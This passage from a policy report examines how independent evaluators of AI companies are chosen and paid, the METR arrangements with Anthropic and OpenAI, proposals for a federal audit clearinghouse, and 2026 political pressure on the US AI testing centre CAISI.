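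### Evaluators with desks at the companies

Two AI companies have gone further than the Accord requires. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the METR team sound more independent than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose or remove its examiners.

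METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Redaction can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that might help other developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader power than the one it described in October. METR printed a table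 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

METR has used its freedom to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please the company would probably not have published that. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR, so a single company's displeasure should worry it less than it worried an audit firm in Gujarat living on small fees.

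Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Some of its choices strain that standard. One of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude to companies. Accenture may do careful work, but an unfavourable finding could hurt its sales. METR has no such business, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its desks there. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

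In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay can undercut a finding about an unreleased model as much as a redaction can, because the public may already be using the model by the time the report appears.

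Access alone is not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, an example of how commentators in this small field tend to be potential auditors.

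### What the law asks of an auditor

American states have mostly required AI companies to disclose outside evaluations without regulating the evaluators' independence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how involved outside evaluators were. The law does not require an audit or define who counts as independent. New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, largely follows California's approach.

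New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit, by an independent auditor, of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor may not have helped develop or distribute the software, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a direct financial interest in either. But the employer still picks the auditor and normally pays. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers in the city and found only 18 that had posted an audit. Employers could decide whether the law covered their software, so a missing audit is not necessarily a violation.

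The EU's AI Act requires private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check certain high-risk systems. They must be independent of the system's provider and its competitors, and they may not sell consulting that would conflict with their judgement. However, the provider can generally choose any notified body. Under a voluntary EU code of practice, companies are expected to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the most capable general-purpose models, with exceptions that include being unable to find any.

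The Digital Services Act has the strictest wording. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission a yearly audit of how they manage risks. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months and must promise not to sell any for the next 12. The auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but the company still selects and pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, where even a three-year limit on auditing the same factory did not prevent false reports.

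Under the AI Act, the European Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, so the vendor does not choose them.

### A clearinghouse for AI audits

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), policy specialists Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose doing this for every audit. They object that AI safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select, which nobody would accept for cars, toys or medicines. They want a federal clearinghouse to stand between the companies and the assessors.

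A vendor that wanted a new model audited would opt in to a clearinghouse scheme and pay a fee. The fee would go into a common fund for audits and help new auditing firms enter the market. The clearinghouse, a neutral intermediary, would then assign the vendor a firm it had already accredited against minimum standards. The government would oversee the accredited firms directly. Auditors would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency, since vendors could no longer reward it with more work.

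| | Gujarat reform | Clearinghouse proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | A neutral federal body | The company |
| Where the money comes from | A central pool | Fees from companies that opt in | The company |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of readings | The government oversees accredited firms | A committee of the company's board receives the reports |
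| Pay for accuracy | A bonus in the second year | Not among the four main recommendations | None announced |

The proposal copies the parts of the Gujarat package that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. But the parts for which Duflo and colleagues have some separate evidence are the bonus and the repeat visits, so oversight of the auditing firms should include repeating some of their tests. Checking a fifth of the audits would not be enough, because an auditor with one AI company as a client would have only a 20% chance of being checked in a year. A Gujarat team with 15 factories, each with a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, had about a 96% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁵). With only six signatories, the clearinghouse could afford to repeat part of every audit, and CAISI could do it where it already has access to the models.

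A repeat measurement also works only if the thing measured stays the same. The Gujarat colleges sampled the same pollutants at the same outlet days later. An AI company may change a model weekly, so it would have to preserve the exact version that the auditor tested. Some of an auditor's work, such as judging whether a company's monitoring is good enough, produces no reading to compare, and a second auditor could honestly disagree with the first.

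Accurate auditing alone may not make AI systems safer. The factories that cleaned up were those that risked losing their electricity, but the Accord attaches no penalty to a bad audit result. An accurate report would still inform buyers and officials.

#### Too few auditors

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited factories in the sample, so the researchers had a large pool from which to assign auditors at random. One AI evaluator, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only three firms can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the vendor has recently worked with two of them, a random draw would have only one firm without recent ties to choose from.

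Demanding accreditation standards could worsen the shortage of auditors, while lax ones could fill the market with weak auditors. Funding new firms would help, but slowly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the client's business is complicated and takes a long time to learn. Longer assignments suit AI, as long as the vendor cannot end them early.

#### Secrecy

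Companies that gave METR access chose it themselves and still withheld evidence from its readers. They would be warier of an auditor they hadn't chosen, particularly one that might audit a rival the following year. Their fear is partly reasonable, because an auditor who learns how a leading model was trained knows valuable secrets. The clearinghouse could offer three names and let the vendor strike out one, bar the auditor's staff from working for competitors for a period, and keep sensitive evidence on the vendor's premises. It should insist on publishing the auditor's conclusions with a list of what the vendor removed, as METR did.

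But a vendor that disliked those terms could stay out of an opt-in scheme. The proposal would work best if large government customers refused to count audits that vendors arranged themselves.

#### Capture of the clearinghouse

A vendor that cannot influence its auditor has reason to influence whoever assigns the auditor. Giving one office the power to assign auditors makes such attempts easier to watch for, but a vendor also gains more if it succeeds.

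Company accounting offers a close example. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Between 2015 and 2017, former board employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG, and one who was still at the board but hoped to join them, gave KPMG confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine. KPMG went back over its files on those audits before the inspectors arrived, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. The board's main protection was the secrecy of its sample, which failed because staff took or wanted jobs at KPMG. A clearinghouse would need strict cooling-off rules for the few people who know which tests it will repeat, or it could choose the tests only on the day it repeats them.

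The fees should also be compulsory, because a handful of companies would supply nearly all the money. If CAISI charged vendors, its fees would have to be compulsory for the same reason.

Neutral assignment came close to becoming law in 2010. That May, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign rating agencies to new structured securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced it with a study, which the SEC published in 2012, and issuers continued to choose their raters. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of when they wrote in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

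A federal clearinghouse would also have political superiors. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why they propose overseeing private auditors. But a president who wanted an easier audit for a favoured vendor could start by replacing the government officials who accredit those auditors.

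## Political pressure on the US testing centre

A president can put pressure on evaluators without a new clearinghouse, because CAISI already answers to him through the Commerce Secretary. In 2026 CAISI lost two directors, reportedly had to stop publishing some of its findings, and came under closer White House control. Official documents and named spokespeople confirm some of this, but the rest comes from unnamed officials, who may have taken sides in the disputes they described.

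### Four days in April

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He started on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which unnamed people said the White House had forced him out. Two of the Post's sources said officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, and one of them said some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment beforehand.

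Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. An unnamed Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. A spokesman then announced that Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, would be "the next Director". Neither the official nor the spokesman gave a reason for dropping Burns.

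The two accounts are compatible, since the White House could have objected to Burns and left Commerce to choose Fall. But Commerce's version does not explain the timing. If the department had simply preferred Fall, it would normally have decided that before Burns started work. The Post's version is also supported by the background: Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

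Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote publicly that Burns was "bumped because of his association with Anthropic". He also said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Ball's opinion is well informed, but he did not say he had witnessed the decision.

If the Post is right, the White House removed an evaluator for having worked at a company it was in a dispute with. That is political pressure, but it is not regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody has shown that a rival vendor asked for the removal.

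### The June order and the halt in publishing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

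The order does not mention CAISI, which had been doing similar work for two years. The three agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order also does not require CAISI to stop publishing anything.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government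 effort".

Rivalry between agencies may explain this better than vendors' influence. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross also disagreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead on AI security, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. None of these accounts mentions a vendor asking for the pause, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

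The reported pause worried at least one of the president's allies in Congress, the Republican senator Ted Budd. On 26 June Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He evidently thought the decision belonged to the White House, since he addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and only copied in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI.

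### A phone call about Anthropic

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Bessent to say that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could be "jailbroken", meaning that users could bypass their safeguards. On Friday night, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. This was the government's most forceful action against an AI vendor.

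The controls covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to switch off both models for everyone within hours, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from five Democrats. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. The government never published its original finding, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak.

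Axios' *They screwed us* reports different accounts from each side. An administration official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and distributed the models anyway. The White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem.

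Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix the weakness, and that it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access to Mythos without being threatened.

Both sides were defending their own conduct, mostly through unnamed people, so neither account settles who was at fault. But much of what the administration's sources said was about Anthropic's manner. One said that because there may be no perfect safeguard, settling the dispute might depend on the company changing its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". An evaluator cannot measure whether officials feel respected, and a vendor cannot prepare for a test of it.

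Amazon could have lost or gained from a shutdown. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024 and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so a shutdown could cost it money and annoy its customers. But it also builds competing models, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Jassy's reason for calling cannot be inferred from these interests. He may have thought the government should know about a dangerous flaw, and a company that finds one ought to report it.

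The bigger problem is that the report went to Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing. A vendor's chief executive could reach him directly, and the government acted a day later. None of the accounts mentions a government test between the call and the controls. Chris Fall, by then CAISI's director, held technical meetings in Washington the following week. CAISI could have checked the report itself. A tester who knows how a jailbreak works can often try it within hours, although judging how much harm it makes possible takes longer.

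Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, around the time the controls ended, Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when the tests took place. If CAISI tested the old safeguards before the release, the government gave more weight to a phone call than to CAISI's work. If it tested them only afterwards, the government imposed the controls without its own evidence. In either case, CAISI did not publish a report, so the public learned its view from the company whose product it had tested.

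Critics thought the government had singled Anthropic out. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute wrote in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". But Semafor reported that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with officials. The cases differ because OpenAI had time to plan its launch around the request, while Anthropic lost products that customers were already using. Still, a campaign aimed only at Anthropic would not explain the restrictions on OpenAI's model.

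The five senators reported that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. Whatever caused the rise, a government decision about one model can be worth far more to competitors than the $300 million in the earlier example of a harsh report. Competitors therefore have good reason to try to influence such decisions.

### What CAISI went on publishing

CAISI's later publications suggest that it did not halt its work completely. On 17 July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed the model's release on 14 August. All three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and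 run them.

The simplest explanation consistent with both these posts and the Journal's report is that officials paused only reports on American models, or only those that might reveal secrets from the new classified tests. The pause could also have ended early, but the 60 days in the executive order ran out around 1 August, and in November the Associated Press (AP) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad, since CAISI was publishing assessments of Chinese models and guidance on methods. It would be more accurate if the AP meant reports on American models.

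The June instruction to pause may only have made an existing practice official. NIST's list of CAISI's posts shows no report devoted to an American model since the joint one with the British institute in December 2024. The Trump administration's version of the centre therefore published evaluations of Chinese models, but not of American ones, throughout its first year.

The newer reports do include American models, as a yardstick. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for that comparison, so it shows that without them, these models are more dangerous than Kimi K3. The testers reported that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, but did not report how well the American safeguards work.

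The findings on Chinese models are mixed. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. An office writing propaganda would have had little reason to include the second finding.

Publishing only some test reports can mislead buyers even when every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests ten Chinese and ten American models, finds serious weaknesses in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese reports. Buyers would see four dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones, although the two groups were equally risky.

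American vendors would gain from this, because Chinese models are taking their customers. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Chinese models had made up more than 30% of weekly US use on one popular platform since February, up from an average of 11% the year before. Officials were considering restrictions on Chinese AI companies at the time. David Sacks, a former White House adviser with investments in many smaller technology firms, publicly opposed them, arguing that they would mainly serve the two largest AI vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic.

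### A resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on the record and said that Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, though the department's April statement had not said so. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in early November.

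Fall's reasons for leaving are not public. He left three weeks after the Anthropic controls ended. Some officials may have blamed CAISI for the episode, or he may have been tired of working around it, but the timing alone does not establish either.

The resignation also came as others in the administration were calling for a stronger centre. Days later Kratsios told a House committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His testimony suggests that he was not trying to shut down government testing. A bill in the House would double CAISI's funding to $20 million a year, though its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed close to $100 million.

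Five senators wrote to three cabinet secretaries and three White House officials on 3 August, asking who decides whether a model is dangerous, what part CAISI plays in that decision, and how a company can answer the evidence against it. They also asked what legal authority officials have to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how officials record those demands.

Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked the department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the removal of documents about its testing agreements, and the block on publishing. He treated both directors as having been forced out, which is well supported for Burns but not for Fall.

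Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship, which the AI Action Plan had directed it to study and, "as appropriate", publish. The summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment covers the model's abilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made AI decisions. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage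 CAISI jointly with him.

If the Commerce official's dates are right, the White House began to share control of CAISI around April, the month Burns left. Cairncross would then have been one of CAISI's managers when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing. This would explain why Budd wrote to him.

On 8 November the AP reported a similar arrangement in a story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI and pointed instead to its new AI task force and the report it had commissioned from the president's science council.

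The Information's sources were serving officials who defended the move, while the AP's had left the government and seemed worried about it. Both groups described closer White House control, so it is probably real, but the details are less certain. Moving three named posts to the White House would leave a record, but an informal request to report there might not. Under an informal arrangement, Lutnick could say he was still in charge, and nobody outside could tell whose instructions the testers were following.

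### Conflicts of interest as a reason to remove experts

Anonymous officials said that Burns's past job at Anthropic had counted against him. A vendor's former employee can have a real conflict of interest, as the section on ethics law explained, but officials can also use conflict rules to remove experts they dislike for other reasons. Two earlier cases show how to tell a real conflict from a pretext.

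In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years and that this threatened their independence. A scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it, but Pruitt exempted state, local and tribal governments that received grants, and he did not bar scientists employed by the industries the EPA regulated.

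Scientists and advocacy groups sued. Two trial courts dismissed their cases, but in February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the change. She later struck the rule down, and the EPA decided not to appeal. Appeals courts in Boston and Washington revived the two dismissed cases. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, the Washington court found that the EPA had ignored its earlier view that grants were not a disqualifying conflict, and had not considered whether the ban would deprive its committees of expertise.

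The courts objected to how the EPA had justified the rule but did not hold that an agency could never exclude its own grant recipients. By the time of their decisions, the rule had been in force for more than two years, and Pruitt and his successor had replaced many of the academics on the committees.

The second case involved more people and less evidence. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. He said that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that only removing every member could restore public trust.

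Two months later, Kanter, whose work on FDA panels appears above, and her colleagues published data in the medical journal JAMA on conflicts of interest that the committee's members had reported. The average share of members with a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, which is less than one person on a committee of 17. Most of the recent conflicts were research funding, not personal income from vaccine makers. The true figure may be somewhat higher because members may not have disclosed every conflict, but it would have to be many times higher to justify dismissing everyone. At least two of the first eight replacements had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck.

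Kennedy also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, and the new administration would otherwise have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority. An elected government may reasonably want to pick its own advisers, although these were expert posts with fixed terms. But officials who want that control should say so openly instead of accusing people of conflicts they do not have.

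In both cases, officials could have used recusal, a narrower remedy than removal. A grant holder can stay out of decisions that affect the grant, and a vaccine adviser with industry funding can sit out one vote. Officials who remove everyone when recusal would be enough probably want something other than impartial advice. It is also a bad sign when they apply a rule to only one side or replace the people they remove with others who have conflicts of their own.

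Burns's case is harder, because he would have had a real conflict of interest for a time. Even if he had given up his Anthropic stock, the impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year. In April 2026 those models were at the centre of the government's concerns about cyberattacks. A director who had to recuse himself from any discussion of Mythos would have been a serious handicap, and Commerce could have given that as its reason for choosing Fall, who had spent his career in government and universities.

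No official publicly said that Burns had a conflict of interest, or explained why recusal would not have been enough. The anonymous accounts refer instead to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which is a different objection. The administration was also more lenient with others. It gave David Sacks waivers to work on AI policy, and it let Kratsios, formerly of Scale AI, share control of a centre that has an agreement with Scale. The ethics rules may permit both, but an administration worried mainly about conflicts would hardly have been strictest with Burns, who had reportedly given up his shares.

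Political pressure may make it harder for CAISI to recruit. An engineer at an AI company who is thinking of joining must now consider that they could sell valuable shares, move to Washington and then lose the job within a week because of a dispute between the White House and their former employer. Kratsios told Congress that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", and most of the people he has in mind work for a vendor.

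### The administration's reasons

The administration's strongest reason for tighter control is national security. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and some of what CAISI learns comes from classified work or unreleased products. The NSA also has far more expertise in cyberattacks than CAISI, which has a $10 million budget. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, agreed that the NSA should be involved.

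This reason supports withholding some details, but not a whole report. CAISI's published work on Kimi K3 includes how many steps of an attack the model completed and how often it succeeded. Officials evidently thought these details were safe to publish, even though anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. They could argue that an unreleased American model needs more secrecy, but that argument is much weaker once the model is on sale. CAISI could then publish a short conclusion and keep its methods classified.

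The second reason is accountability. The president is elected, and CAISI has no independence in law. If its staff could ignore the White House, no elected official would answer for its mistakes. A president is therefore entitled to decide that CAISI should work on cyberattacks before other risks, or to choose a director who shares his priorities.

None of this requires him to control what a test finds. The government already treats some technical work this way. Presidents set economic policy and appoint the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but they do not choose the unemployment figure. If they did, voters could not hold them accountable for unemployment. Likewise, voters could not hold a president accountable for a promise that American AI is safe if he could choose the test results. Secrecy also weakens the accountability argument, because voters cannot judge an instruction that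 nobody will confirm.

The third reason is that CAISI might matter more if it were closer to the president. In June the decision to restrict Anthropic's models went through Bessent and Lutnick, and CAISI's director appears only in the meetings that followed. Testers working alongside Kratsios and Cairncross might have been able to offer evidence before the controls took effect. Some of the people the AP describes also expected the move to bring CAISI more money.

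This argument has force, since even an independent evaluator does little good if nobody consults it. But CAISI could gain influence without giving up control of its reports. For example, the White House could require officials to ask for CAISI's assessment before restricting a model, and let CAISI decide what goes in it. The reported changes seem to have reduced CAISI's control instead. The White House gained authority over CAISI's leaders, and CAISI published less about American models.

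### Whether anyone altered a finding

There is no public evidence that a political official changed a CAISI test result or told its staff to reach a particular conclusion. Critics cited by the AP worried that officials could alter or mute findings in future. There is some evidence of muting, mainly the Journal's report of the June instruction.

Khanna's complaint about censorship results is the closest thing to a documented change in what CAISI reports. But CAISI may have dropped the tests to save time, moved the results into classified reports, or decided the tests were not very useful. Dropping them also does little to help American vendors, who would benefit from bad publicity about Chinese models. A wish to avoid offending China is a more likely political motive, though nobody has shown that it played a part.

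Some evidence suggests that CAISI's testers kept their independence. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, they praised its safeguards just after the administration had punished the company. CAISI also produced the Kimi K3 assessment jointly with the British institute, so an American official who wanted to change its conclusions would have needed the British testers to agree.

This evidence is seriously limited because outsiders can check only what CAISI publishes. A softened report on an American model would now most likely stay inside the government, and its readers there would have no earlier draft to compare it with.

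## Legal structures that separate testing from politics

Congress has never passed a law on what CAISI must test, what it must publish or who may overrule it, so an official who told it to hold back a finding would probably break no statute. Many other public bodies that measure or investigate things have laws that make it harder to dismiss their leaders, or that set out how they must work and when they must publish. In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of the protection against dismissal, so the rules on work and publication now matter more.

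### Founding statutes and the power to dismiss

A founding statute fixes a body's duties and place in government, so that only Congress can change them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has such a statute. Its commissioner serves a four-year term, but the law does not stop the president from ending it early. On 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by 258,000, President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that someone had rigged the figures. The bureau carried on with the same methods. Its routine protected the figures, because career staff compile them and the commissioner normally sees them only when they are finished.

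Congress gave the heads of many other agencies stronger protection, allowing the president to remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. It reversed itself on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all three as executive power.

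The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court left some exceptions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of the Fed's history. It also accepted that a body with no executive power may be exempt, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work.

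CAISI doesn't make rules, judge cases or sue anyone, so a lawyer could argue that its director exercises no executive power. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". But that passage was about work done to help Congress, and the Court added that Congress may not "foist" independent agencies on the president. CAISI sits inside the Commerce Department and advises federal buyers and security agencies, so it looks like part of the president's administration. A clause protecting its director from dismissal would be hard to defend in court.

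Giving CAISI more power would make the tenure clause even harder to defend. If Congress let CAISI block a dangerous release, CAISI would plainly be enforcing a law against private companies. Congress can try to give the head of a testing agency secure tenure or give the agency real authority, but after *Slaughter* it probably can't do both inside the executive branch.

The Court did not decide what happens to lower-ranking officials, which matters because career staff choose most of CAISI's tests. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the opinion's language is broad enough to threaten civil service protections, although other precedents support them. Zachary Price, another law professor, argues in Notice & Comment's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* that those protections should survive, because superiors can usually overrule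 a civil servant without dismissing them. He also thinks they matter more than protection for agency heads, because a dismissed commissioner can expect to find another good job, whereas a career official may depend on the salary. Many of CAISI's engineers are an exception, since AI companies would readily hire them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, split an agency's powers, set a minimum number of members for a decision, or require more than a simple majority. It can also impose general rules of procedure, whose legitimacy the Supreme Court has never questioned. For example, Congress could require a five-member testing board to publish every report unless four members voted to withhold it. The president could still dismiss members who voted to publish, but replacing them would take time and attract attention.

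### Money that a superior cannot withhold

A testing body can lose its budget even if its director's job is secure. Roll Call reports that Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, so the center could receive less.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has one of the strongest funding arrangements in the government. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by law, without waiting for Congress to vote each year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. In July 2025 Congress cut the limit by almost half. The arrangement protected the bureau from yearly bargaining, but not from a director who did not want the money or a Congress determined to reduce it.

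Congress could fund CAISI for several years at once and set a minimum amount. It could also copy a rule for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The NTSB must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no other agency may demand to review it first. This lets Congress see the original request before anyone cuts it, though it doesn't guarantee the money.

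### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting duties of promoting civilian nuclear power and deciding whether reactors were safe. In 1964 and 1965 scientists working for it updated an earlier estimate of the harm a severe reactor accident could do. The reactors in the new study were larger, and the predicted harm was much worse. The commission did not publish the results, which came out in 1973 after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. By then, engineers from the commission's own laboratories had testified at public hearings that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

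Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the promotion of nuclear power went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Four years after the regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential inquiry found that the regulator had kept some of its predecessor's promotional outlook and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of its staff had come from the old commission and still dealt with the same companies.

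The separation has also weakened. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear power. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in 2025.

The Commerce Department combines similar duties. It promotes exports of American AI, and it houses CAISI, which both tests AI and serves as industry's main contact in government. Moving CAISI out of the department would remove the most direct pressure to protect sales, but judging by Three Mile Island, CAISI would then also need new leadership, new hiring and habits of open disagreement.

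### How accident investigators work

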